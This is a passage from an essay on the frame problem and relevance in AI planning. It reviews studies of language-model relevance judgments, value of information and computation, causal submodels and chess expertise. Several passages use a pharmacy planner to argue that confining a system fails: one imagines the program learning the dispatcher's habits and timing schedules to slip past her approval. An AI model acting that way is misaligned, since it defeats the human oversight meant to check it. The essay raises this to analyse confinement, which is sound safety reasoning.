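One of their examples compares a paramecium, a single-celled animal, with a porpoise. Both live in water, but at the paramecium's size water is like syrup, and the animal has to drill its way through. The stickiness barely affects the porpoise, which needs a body shape that suits fast-flowing water. Even with a complete physical description of water, we couldn't tell which of its properties mattered without also having a description of the animal.

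Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies the argument to language models. He writes that engineers supplied both the models' training data, however large, and the objective of completing text. He concludes that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

The pharmacy can confine a planner that uses a hand-written planning file by leaving the dispatcher out of its frame. Confinement would be this easy for any algorithm that could never get outside its designers' frame, but a language model's frame includes a large share of everything people have written, much of it about people like the dispatcher. Engineers chose the objective of predicting text, but they didn't decide which facts bear on heating soup. A language model still inferred that a kitchen robot had no action for turning on the microwave.

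The fourth premise has a further weakness. Jaeger and colleagues define a feature's relevance by how it helps or hinders an organism's goals, but this definition works just as well for goals assigned by someone else. A closed bridge stops deliveries whether the goal of making them is the program's own or was assigned to it. Jaeger would answer that an animal's goals, unlike a program's, arise from its own organization. That difference is real, but it is hard to see how it could change which facts are relevant to the deliveries.

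Jaeger and colleagues also accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, and deny only that they can capture all of it. Mimicry is enough to undermine confinement. If the program learned the dispatcher's habits and timed its schedules to get past her, the pharmacy would be no better off because the program had only mimicked relevance realization.

### Values as relevance filters

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that language models have no goals of their own, but thinks they can still judge relevance because they have absorbed human values. He uses "values" to mean any systematic preferences, including a preference for cheaper goods. In animals, values save time by ruling out actions in advance. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without first finding out whether it is poisonous. Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary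 epistemology, called such mechanisms *vicarious selectors* because they reject a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the animal.

People's values are too numerous and too vague to write down. A buyer might consider a product's price, safety, looks, bulk and endless other criteria, and Heylighen argues that even 24 would be impossible to score and weigh exactly. People still choose, using preferences they mostly couldn't state. Language models pick up many of these preferences, along with facts, by learning statistical patterns from what people write. A model asked to make the pharmacy's deliveries more punctual might suggest an earlier start, and wouldn't evaluate whether the patients could move closer to the depot.

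Heylighen then rejects the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He argues that an intelligence without absorbed values would face the frame problem, since it would have to evaluate more outcomes than any physical computer could. For the same reason, he dismisses the worry that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation.

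The frame problem doesn't establish this much. A chess program can't evaluate every possible game either, yet it plays very well using approximate scores. A planner with an unpleasant goal could presumably manage with approximations too. It could also use human judgments of relevance without sharing human goals, as a fraudster does when he works out what his victims care about.

Human values wouldn't filter out the dispatcher, either. People have written a lot about getting around their supervisors, including advice to wait until the boss is busy before asking for a signature. A sense of relevance learned from such writing would probably mark her as important.

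### Sorting ten facts

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested relevance judgments directly by giving 13 models the same route-planning problem. Each model plays a city guide helping a visitor get to the library. The prompt lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, delayed trains, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to decide which facts affect the route. It is then told that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum after the library, which makes the train delays relevant.

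Each model answered five times, and each answer was scored out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the nine small open models averaged 28.0. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 5.4 in its basic form but 27.8 in a version with extra training in following instructions.

These scores are weak evidence. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, although Oka hid the models' names. Oka posed only one problem, and some of the small models gave exactly the same answer all five times. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

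Even a perfect score would show only that a model can sort a list of ten facts someone has picked out for it, whereas nobody narrowed down the facts for Dennett's robots.

### Finding what matters in a pile of documents

In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which the relevant facts are scattered through more text than a model can read at once. They based their system, R3Con, on the theory of relevance realization. In their main example, the task is to work out whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. The novel *Dracula* consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings.

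One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship. This doesn't answer the question on its own, but the captain wrote in his last log entry that he planned to tie his hands to the wheel, and descriptions elsewhere reveal that the strange man on board was Dracula. The cutting is relevant because of what the other documents contain, much like the football result that was evidence about the beer in a friend's fridge.

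R3Con works in stages:

1. A language model reads each document separately and summarizes what it contributes to the question.
2. The model reads every document again, this time with the summaries of all the others. It doesn't see its earlier summary of the same document, which might mislead it.
3. It designs a structure for the evidence, such as a table of deaths with their causes, and fills it in from the original documents.
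4. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes and runs programs, uses the summaries and the structure to answer.

The researchers compared R3Con with nine other methods on two sets of questions about collections of real documents. On CorpusQA, where a question can draw on hundreds of documents, R3Con answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 50.8% for the best other method. On Loong, which covers academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, R3Con scored 37.4% and the best other method 29.0%. R3Con led by 27 points on CorpusQA's financial questions but was level with the best other method on Loong's legal cases.

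Judging relevance first made a large difference. Removing the summaries lowered R3Con's score to 52.6% on CorpusQA and 24.0% on Loong, while removing the structure lowered it only to 63.2% and 33.0%. With the summaries, R3Con scored 71% using a small, cheap model, at a cost of $439. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, scored 70% using the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5, at a cost of $1,625.

The results give less support to the theory that inspired the system. According to the theory, a reader's sense of what is relevant changes as understanding grows, which is why R3Con reads everything twice. Yet Theologitis and colleagues report that using fewer rounds lowers accuracy only slightly. With a single round, the model summarizes each document without knowing what is in the others, so most of the benefit probably comes from summarizing with the question in mind. A designer could have thought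 of this useful technique without a theory of relevance realization.

R3Con also had advantages that a planner often lacks. Someone had asked it a definite question, and the documents contained the answer.

### Asking for facts that nobody has mentioned

The pharmacy's program may have no record that one driver has to be back by ten. It can ask the dispatcher, but first it has to identify drivers' return times as something to ask about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. A language model received a request and incomplete records. Before submitting a plan, it could question an operator who knew several more facts about the day.

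The researchers used a conventional optimization program to calculate how much each hidden fact mattered. They gave every plan x a loss L, which is 0 for the best possible plan, 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The importance of a fact h is then

Δ(h) = minₓ max{ L(x without h), L(x with h) }.

Each plan has two possible losses, one if the fact holds and one if it doesn't. Δ is the larger of these two losses for the plan whose larger loss is smallest. If one plan is best either way, Δ is zero and there is no point in asking whether the fact holds. If every plan risks a large loss, Δ is large.

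This measure distinguishes facts that change the best decision from facts that only make its outcome worse. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup reduced the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but didn't change the best blend, so its Δ was zero once the model knew the other facts. The price of maltose changed the best blend, and its Δ was 0.093.

A fact's importance can also depend on what other facts the model has been given. In a task about shared rides, one vehicle had to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact had a Δ of 0.353 for a model given only the records, but only 0.007 for one given all the other hidden facts. The Δ of a rule that no ride could last more than 25 minutes rose from zero with only the records to 0.141 with the other hidden facts. Kwisthout's example of rain and football matches involved the same difficulty.

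Many of the important facts had "twins", which were similar facts about other things but didn't affect the best plan. In the ride-sharing task, one twin was that the other vehicle had to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important. A model that asked about everything would learn important facts and twins equally often. The operator answered only questions about particular things, so a model couldn't just ask whether there were any other constraints.

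| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible to carry out | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. So they could usually make a workable plan once they knew the situation, but they were poor at finding it out. On 17 of the larger tasks, their slight preference for important facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

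The models could revise a rejected plan twice, and this helped even when they had done a poor job of asking questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 with revisions. Being able to correct a plan later makes relevance judgments less critical, as Dennett suggested, but a pharmacy could strand a van if it learns its drivers' hours only after a plan fails.

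The test is harsh in some ways, since a real dispatcher would probably answer if the program asked whether anything was unusual that morning. The researchers ran each model once per task, with a simulated operator. Three of the four models belong to cheaper "Flash" lines, so stronger models may well ask better questions.

The models' failures also don't show a limit on what algorithms can do. The optimization program that labelled the facts was an algorithm, and the models had access to a similar program. They could have used it to work out the best plan for each possible answer to a question, then asked only the questions whose answers would change the plan. Tang and colleagues propose testing an agent that does roughly this. The agent would still have to think of the possible questions, which in this test meant imagining what the records might have left out.

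### What the tests can settle

Together with the earlier microwave example, these results show that language models can learn useful relevance judgments, and they do this best when the relevant facts are somewhere in their input. A high score on any of these tests wouldn't refute the small-world argument, which might seem to predict failure, because Jaeger and colleagues allow for mimicry and set no limit on how good it can be. To make the argument testable, they would have to name a task at which mimicry must fail.

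The best candidate would be a situation unlike anything in a model's training, in which the model had to notice that a new kind of fact had become important. None of these tests includes such a situation. Oka's city is ordinary, and the hidden facts in the planning tasks are common ones, such as broken-down trucks and lapsed certificates. A model might handle all of these and still fail in an unfamiliar situation, as the taxi network did.

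The planning test bears on confinement because the operator knew the missing facts. To ask better questions, a model would need to predict what the operator knew and how they would reply. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator, and when a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies didn't include the fact that would have corrected it. A planner that expected this would ask a specific question after a rejection that gave no reason. If the pharmacy's dispatcher is the only person who knows that a driver has to leave at ten, a program can plan deliveries better by modelling what she knows and when she is likely to mention it.

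## The value of information as a rule for what to model

Tang and colleagues measured a hidden fact's importance by the worst loss a planner might suffer from not knowing it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard published an older measure in 1966 that uses probabilities instead. This measure, the *value of information*, is how much learning a fact before deciding is expected to improve the decision. Howard asked how much someone should pay for information, but the same calculation can serve as a rule for what to model. Under this rule, a planner represents a fact if its value outweighs the effort of finding it out and reasoning about it.

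### Whether to check the bridge

Suppose a van can reach the northern suburbs by two routes. Route A crosses the bridge and takes 30 minutes if the bridge is open, or 60 if it is closed and the van has to turn back. Route B avoids the bridge and always takes 40 minutes. The chance that the bridge is closed is 0.2.

- Without checking, the van does best to take route A, which averages 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 minutes.
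- If the program checks first, the van takes A when the bridge is open and B when it is closed, which averages 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 minutes.

Knowing about the bridge is therefore worth 4 minutes. In general, if U(a, f) is how well action a turns out when the fact is f,

VOI = E[ maxₐ U(a, f) ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, f) ].

In the first term, the planner learns the fact and then chooses. In the second, it has to choose without knowing.

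If the chance of closure were 0.02, the fact would be worth only 0.4 minutes. If route B took 70 minutes, the fact would be worth nothing, because A would be faster even with the bridge closed. A closure would still double the van's journey time, but it would not change the choice of route. With the original times, the fact is worth most when the chance of closure is one third. The two routes then take equally long on average, and checking saves about 6.7 minutes.

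The value of a check also depends on how many vans use the answer. Suppose a check takes the equivalent of one minute of a van's time. For one van, the check is worthwhile when the chance of closure is 0.2 but not when it is 0.02. For a company sending 100 vans to the northern suburbs, one check would save an average of 400 minutes in the first case and 40 in the second, so the company should check in both. These figures count only the benefit of knowing about the bridge, not the benefit of anything the program might do to keep it open.

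The formula does not depend on what the fact is about. Suppose deliveries on an ambitious schedule average 30 minutes if the dispatcher approves it and 60 if she sends it back. Deliveries on a cautious schedule, which she always approves, average 40. If she rejects one ambitious schedule in five, knowing her decision in advance is worth 4 minutes, the same as knowing about the bridge.

### The value of computation

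Thinking can improve a decision in the same way as looking something up, and it also has a cost. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use a definition that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991. Let b be the planner's current beliefs, and U(b) the expected result of the best action given those beliefs. The *value of computation* of a step c, such as simulating one route, is

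VOC(c, b) = E[U(b_end)] − U(b) − E[total cost].

Here b_end is what the planner believes after taking step c and then any further steps worth taking, and the total cost covers all of them. The planner keeps taking the step with the highest value until no step has a positive value, and then it acts.

Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, applied this rule to the board game Othello, using approximate values. A position is irrelevant if no change in its estimated value could change which move looks best, just as the bridge is irrelevant when route B takes 70 minutes. The program won six of eight games against a standard search method that looked six moves ahead, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, but the reduction in computation is large.

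The value of further computation, before subtracting the resources it uses, should never be negative, because a planner can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents built on language models, whose decisions can get worse with more computation. Presumably a language model can't simply ignore misleading reasoning it has already written.

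### Stopping too early

A planner can rarely calculate the value of computation exactly, because it would have to consider every sequence of further steps and all their possible results. Callaway and colleagues tested small planning problems in which each place on a branching path held a reward or a penalty, and the planner could give up some reward to find out which. Each place could be unexamined, known to be good, or known to be bad, so a problem with 15 places has 3¹⁵ possible states of knowledge, or about 14 million, and one with 31 places has about 600 trillion. Finding the best strategy for examining places in the larger problem would have taken more than six hours, so the researchers didn't attempt it.

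The usual shortcut is to assume that the next step will be the last:

VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c),

where b′ is what the planner believes after that one step. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager for whom this works badly. A tornado is approaching, and she can run simulations of whether it will hit a city. Evacuating the city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20. She starts with a 10% chance of a hit, so staying put has an expected cost of 2 and she should evacuate.

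If one simulation shows no hit, the estimated chance falls to 5%. The expected cost of staying is then 1, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation can't improve her decision and has a one-step value of zero. After two simulations without a hit, the chance is about 3.3% and the expected cost of staying is 0.67. There is an 85.5% chance that both simulations will show no hit, so running two is worth 0.855 × 0.33, or about 0.29. A manager who looked only one step ahead would run no simulations if they cost anything.

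Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the shortcut never continues computing when the best possible method would stop, but it may stop when further computation would be worthwhile. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the assumption "untenable in general", yet their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat standard search while examining far fewer positions.

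### Learning which thoughts are worth having

Callaway and colleagues had their program learn an estimate of the value of computation. The benefit of thinking should lie between the benefit of taking one step and the benefit of knowing everything. Their program therefore estimates it as a weighted average of three quantities, minus a weighted cost:

- the value of one more step
- the value of perfect information about everything uncertain
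- the value of perfect information about only the things relevant to that step.

The program learns the weights through practice. It achieved 99.1% of the best possible score when choosing which of several options to simulate, and 98.4% on the planning problems small enough to solve exactly. In the tornado problem, the program chose a simulation in a few milliseconds, while running one could take hours.

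In one test, the researchers also calculated which weights best fitted the exact values. The value of one more step was enough on its own when thinking carried a high penalty, but the value of perfect information mattered more when the penalty was low, because the planner could take more steps.

The third quantity requires someone to specify which uncertainties are relevant to each computation, and Callaway and colleagues leave this to the designer. This was easy in the tornado example because simulating one city gives information only about that city. It would be harder in the pharmacy example, where simulating a route might give information about drivers' hours or what the dispatcher will accept.

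### Information that is worth little

A planner can choose badly if it follows the seemingly simpler rule of investigating whatever would reduce its uncertainty most. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) gives an example with two unknown facts. One is as uncertain as a coin toss, but a wrong guess about it does almost no harm. The other is easier to guess, but a wrong guess does a lot of harm. The planner will investigate the first fact, and Tuisov proves that this choice can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of what investigating the second would be worth.

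For the pharmacy, the coin toss might be which side of the street a patient's door is on. If a wrong guess wastes a tenth of a minute, knowing the answer gives one bit of information and saves 0.05 minutes on average. Knowing whether the bridge is closed gives only 0.72 bits but saves 4 minutes.

Tuisov also proves a limit in the other direction. If the largest possible loss is L and a computation supplies I nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the computation's one-step value before costs is at most L√(I/2). So a planner can safely ignore a fact that carries almost no information, unless a mistake could cause an extremely large loss. But the limit is loose. For a bridge with a 0.02 chance of closure, it is about 4.4 minutes, while the true value is 0.4 minutes.

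Information and decision value coincide exactly when the task is to state probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Developers use this kind of score when they first train language models to predict text. A model trained this way benefits from representing anything that improves its predictions, even if no one will base a decision on it. A planner scored only on deliveries benefits from representing the side of the street only if that changes what it does.

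### Choosing a submodel

Once a planner knows a great many causes and effects, it has to decide which of them to use for a given question. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, call this the *causal frame problem*. They assume that a person's knowledge forms a large network of causes, the full model P, and that the person answers a question with a *submodel* P*, which leaves some variables out. The best submodel is the one that minimizes

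KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the submodel's probabilities for the answer are from the full model's and is zero when they agree. The second term is a penalty for using the submodel, such as a fixed amount for each variable. The planner should therefore drop any variable that adds nothing to what it has already observed. If ice affects deliveries only by closing the bridge, a planner that has observed that the bridge is closed can leave the ice out of its model.

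Icard and Goodman first apply this to a *hidden Markov model*, in which something unobserved changes over time and leaves observable signs. In their example, air pressure is high or low each day and has a 90% chance of staying the same overnight. The sky matches the pressure 80% of the time, with sun for high pressure and clouds for low. In principle, every earlier day is evidence about today's pressure, so the full model extends infinitely far into the past. But if each day in the submodel carries a penalty of 0.02, the best submodel includes only three days. When the pressure changes more often, the past is less informative and the best number falls to two or one. Above a penalty of 0.148 per day, one day is best in all nine versions they tried. When the pressure is persistent, lowering the penalty adds more days, but the best number is finite for any penalty above zero.

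In the second example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and you want to guess whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, but she may also have lost her usual gloves. The full model includes both explanations, while the submodel leaves out the lost gloves. In one version, each explanation has a prior probability of 50%, and either would certainly make her wear the cycling gloves. The full model then gives a 67% chance that she has her bicycle, and the submodel gives 95%.

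The submodel is badly overconfident, but it can lead to better guesses. Suppose you guess by picking one possible situation at random, according to your model's probabilities. With the full model, you would guess "bicycle" 67% of the time and be right 56% of the time. With the submodel, you would guess "bicycle" 95% of the time and be right 66% of the time. Overconfidence helps here because it makes you choose "bicycle", the likelier answer, more often.

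A planner that always chose the likelier answer would be right 67% of the time with either model, so the submodel's advantage comes from a crude decision rule. Averaged over more than seven million settings of the probabilities, the full model did better by 0.024, where a correct guess is worth 1. The lost gloves are therefore worth including only if the burden of modeling them is less than 0.024 on the same scale, which might easily be true for a planner with plenty of computing power.

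### Why people ignore other causes

Psychologists have found that people often overlook alternative causes of an event, a tendency they call *alternative neglect*. People do this much more when predicting an effect than when working backwards to a cause. If you ask someone how likely an order is to be late when the bridge is closed, they may forget that a van could also break down. If you ask whether a late order means the bridge was closed, they are more likely to remember breakdowns.

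Icard and Goodman show that this pattern could be an efficient use of effort. Someone who ignores every other cause when explaining a late order will be almost certain that the bridge was closed, a serious error. Ignoring breakdowns when predicting lateness only makes the estimate somewhat too low. Across many settings, the average divergence from the full model was 0.357 for predictions. For explanations, it was 0.916 if the effect had a 5% chance of happening without any of the listed causes, and 1.740 if that chance was 1%.

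This account depends on how people use their models. If they calculate the probabilities accurately, ignoring the other cause loses 0.174 units of value in prediction and 0.378 in explanation, which fits the psychologists' findings. If they guess from a single imagined case, the losses are 0.198 in prediction and 0.044 in explanation, so neglect should be more common in explanation. People also ignore alternatives in some predictions where doing so leads to a gross error. Icard and Goodman suggest that people may adjust their models to the general type of question rather than to each case.

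### Finding the submodel without searching everything

Icard and Goodman admit that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view, since it compares submodels with a full model that the reasoner lacks the resources to consult. In *The Causal Frame Problem*, Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017) object to any method that finds everything relevant before reasoning, because the relevant part of the network may itself be so large that the reasoner never gets past the first step.

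They propose doing both at once. The reasoner starts from the variable it wants to predict and moves back one cause at a time. At each step, it calculates the lowest and highest answers that the remaining causes could produce.

Suppose the pharmacy's program has to estimate how likely an order is to be late on the day of a football match. The match affects the size of the crowd, the crowd affects traffic, and traffic affects the delivery. The program starts with traffic. An order has a 70% chance of being late if the road is jammed and a 10% chance if it is clear, so the answer must lie between 10% and 70%, whatever the match does to the crowd. If the program warns patients only when the chance exceeds 80%, it can stop there, but if the threshold is 50%, it must also consider the crowd. If a crowd makes a jam 60% likely and no crowd makes it 10% likely, the chance of lateness lies between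 16% and 46%, and the program can stop without estimating how many people the match will attract.

This is a good partial answer to what Fodor called Hamlet's problem, the problem of when to stop thinking. The program can rule out that anything further back would change its decision, but only because it already has a correct network that links all these causes.

### When the best model grows

The best model is usually small, but it grows as modelling gets cheaper or as more depends on the decision. There is a short proof for the case in which a planner pays a fixed price per variable. Let L(M) be the loss from model M's errors and n(M) its number of variables. Suppose M is the best model at price k, and M′ is the best at a lower price k′. Then

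L(M) + k·n(M) ≤ L(M′) + k·n(M′)
L(M′) + k′·n(M′) ≤ L(M) + k′·n(M).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the loss terms gives (k − k′)·n(M) ≤ (k − k′)·n(M′). Since k > k′, M′ has at least as many variables as M. Only the ratio of the stakes to k matters, so multiplying the stakes by 100 has the same effect as dividing k by 100.

The larger model need not contain everything in the smaller one, since one set of variables may replace another. The model does not have to keep growing either, because a variable that changes no decision will be left out if including it takes any effort. The lost gloves would also be left out in the version of Mary's story where the submodel led to better guesses.

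Hay and colleagues prove a similar relationship for the amount of thinking. If each step reduces the payoff by a fixed amount, the best method takes, on average, at most as many steps as the value of perfect information divided by that amount. If a step takes a tenth of a minute and perfect information about the bridge is worth 4 minutes, the limit is 40 steps. For 100 vans it is 4,000. The limit applies only to the average, and a particular decision may take many more steps if the evidence remains evenly balanced.

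A program with only enough computing power to model three variables might use all three for roads. With more computing power, it would add the next most valuable variable, which might be the dispatcher.

### Valuing a fact before modelling it

To calculate that information about the bridge was worth 4 minutes, the program needed the chance of closure and the travel time for each route, so it already had a small model of the bridge. If a planner must model a fact to find out whether the fact is worth modelling, the rule seems to save it no work.

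Estimating the value of computation can lead to a similar regress, because deciding what to think about, which researchers call *metareasoning*, also takes time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources used for metareasoning are unavailable for solving the problem, so the planner has to decide how much to use. Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, prove that the best possible metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning itself, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than a fixed power of the original work. They still consider it impractical, partly because the planner must then divide its time between planning and metareasoning. Deciding how to divide that time requires more reasoning, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for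 Planning*, argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, though a limited amount can do better than either.

This regress, like Dreyfus's, stops if the planner can respond directly, in this case with a learned estimate. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make this estimate for agents built on language models. During training, the agent completes a task twice from the same point, where it may write up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning in one run and up to 1,024 in the other. The network learns to predict how much the longer reasoning improves the final result and how much later work it saves. When the agent is working, it chooses between the two limits by comparing this prediction with a threshold that depends on its remaining budget, so it doesn't have to run both versions.

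This agent solved 73.8% of programming problems, compared with 73.0% when it always reasoned at length, and its model used about half as many tokens. On one memory test it scored 81.3%, compared with 71.0% for always reasoning briefly and 74.8% for always reasoning at length. On another it also scored 81.3%, but always reasoning at length scored 83.9%. The network for the memory tests learned from at most 24 pairs of runs.

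Language models don't seem to acquire this skill just by learning to reason. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams with one token budget per exam and a stated point value for each question. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and spent less effort on later ones. The correlation between a question's points and the effort it received was 0.00 in five-question exams and only 0.11 in twenty-question exams. Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread their effort more evenly, but didn't shift it towards the questions worth most. Five of the seven were fairly small open models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

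Agents appear to do better when they explicitly decide which work is worth doing next. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) does this, and it improved results in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a language model estimated probabilities before it acts, so that it can weigh the expected value of what it might find against the resources that exploring further would use.

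Learned estimates avoid the regress for facts that resemble ones the planner has dealt with before. A program that has learned from hundreds of road closures can guess, without first modelling water mains, that a burst one is worth tracking. But it has no basis for estimating the value of facts unlike any it has dealt with.

A planner can still estimate how much it is losing to something it doesn't understand. If it loses 300 minutes a week to late deliveries that its model can't explain, finding the cause is worth up to that much, whatever the cause turns out to be. People may do something similar. Icard and Goodman cite evidence that people add a new cause to their model when events seem to contradict it.

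## How expert human planners narrow their attention

Experienced planners rarely seem to calculate how useful a fact is before they consider it. In a position with about thirty legal moves, a strong chess player seriously considers only a few. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how players do this, and *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* describes how chess then became a model task for research on expertise.

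### Seeing groups of pieces

De Groot showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this test and added boards with randomly placed pieces. A master recalled far more of the real positions than a novice did but barely more of the random ones, so the master didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, as single items. A castled king with its rook and three pawns might be one chunk to a master and five separate pieces to a novice. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up there by chance.

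Simon and Chase also thought that the patterns masters perceive bring good moves to mind, and players' eye movements fit this idea. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which experts with an average rating of 2238 and intermediate players with an average of 1786 looked for the best move (the average rated player has about 1500). The experts directed a larger share of their glances at pieces that mattered to the best move, and the difference appeared within the first five glances. Experts therefore judge much of what is relevant before any long deliberation. These judgments depend on what they have seen before, so common patterns come to mind faster than rare ones.

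### A familiar solution blocks a better one

The first pattern that comes to mind can stop people from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with imaginary water jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

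Luchins gave people five water-jug problems that could be solved by the same method, then two that also had a shorter solution. For example, to get 20 units using jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units, people could use the old method of filling the 49-unit jug, then pouring off 23 units once and 3 units twice. It is easier to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3. Over 80% of people missed the shorter method. When Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with only 5% of a control group that skipped the first five problems.

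In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested strong chess players on a position that contained two checkmates. One was a "smothered mate", a well-known sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's escape, and it took five moves. The other was less familiar and took three. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. The researchers also used a second version of the position, with one bishop moved so that only the three-move mate worked.

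| Players | Number | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Found it when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, candidate masters did no better than average players did without it. These groups are about three standard deviations apart in chess skill, and the weaker player would normally have no chance of winning a game. The groups were small, so the 50% for international masters means three people out of six, but the trend is clear. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

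Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something quicker. The same researchers tracked players' eyes in another experiment with two such mates. According to Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, the players said they were searching for alternatives but kept looking at the squares involved in the mate they had already found. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, conclude that a player's first idea draws attention to information that fits it, without the player realizing. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a similar bias may help explain why radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan can miss another.

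Some earlier evidence that expertise makes people rigid is weaker. In one study, researchers changed the rules of bridge, and experts had more trouble than novices adapting to the deeper changes, though the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a different game, in which nobody is yet an expert. The players in their own study faced an ordinary chess problem.

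### Players who looked further

All six grandmasters escaped the effect without searching longer. They found the shorter mate a median of 7 seconds after spotting the smothered mate, while the players who never found it gave up after 8 or 9. Bilalić and colleagues think the grandmasters had stored the rarer pattern well enough to recall it that quickly. If so, they found the shorter mate because they knew more chess, rather than because they were more open-minded in general.

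People also look further when the familiar idea fails. Sheridan and Reingold gave 17 experts and 17 novices a position in which a familiar attacking move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from that move's corner of the board. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players could see the blunder wouldn't work, but had no such warning when the move was good. They used only one position where the familiar move was good, so the tie between experts and novices is weak evidence that skill makes no difference.

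Practice can redirect attention without broadening it much. In an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, 10 of 12 players used a smothered mate and missed two shorter solutions. They then practised problems that used one of the shorter solutions. When they saw the original position again, they found the solution they had practised but still missed the other one. None of these experiments tested the simplest cue, telling players where else to look.

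These results qualify the idea that people add a cause to their model when events contradict the model. Someone who plans the pharmacy's routes by hand will notice a closed bridge, because the van comes back with its orders undelivered. If her usual route is five minutes slower than another, the orders still arrive and nothing prompts her to look for a faster route.

### What people notice in a maze

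The chess experiments identify things that experts miss, but they don't provide a general rule for what a planner should consider. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose one. They call a simplified model of a task a *construal*, and define its value of representation as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here the construal c is the set of causes and effects that the planner includes, and π_c is the best plan according to that simplified model. U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of items included. According to the theory of *value-guided construal*, people tend to choose construals with a high VOR. Icard and Goodman's rational submodels involve a similar tradeoff, but they are scored on the accuracy of their probabilities, while a construal is scored on the plan it produces.

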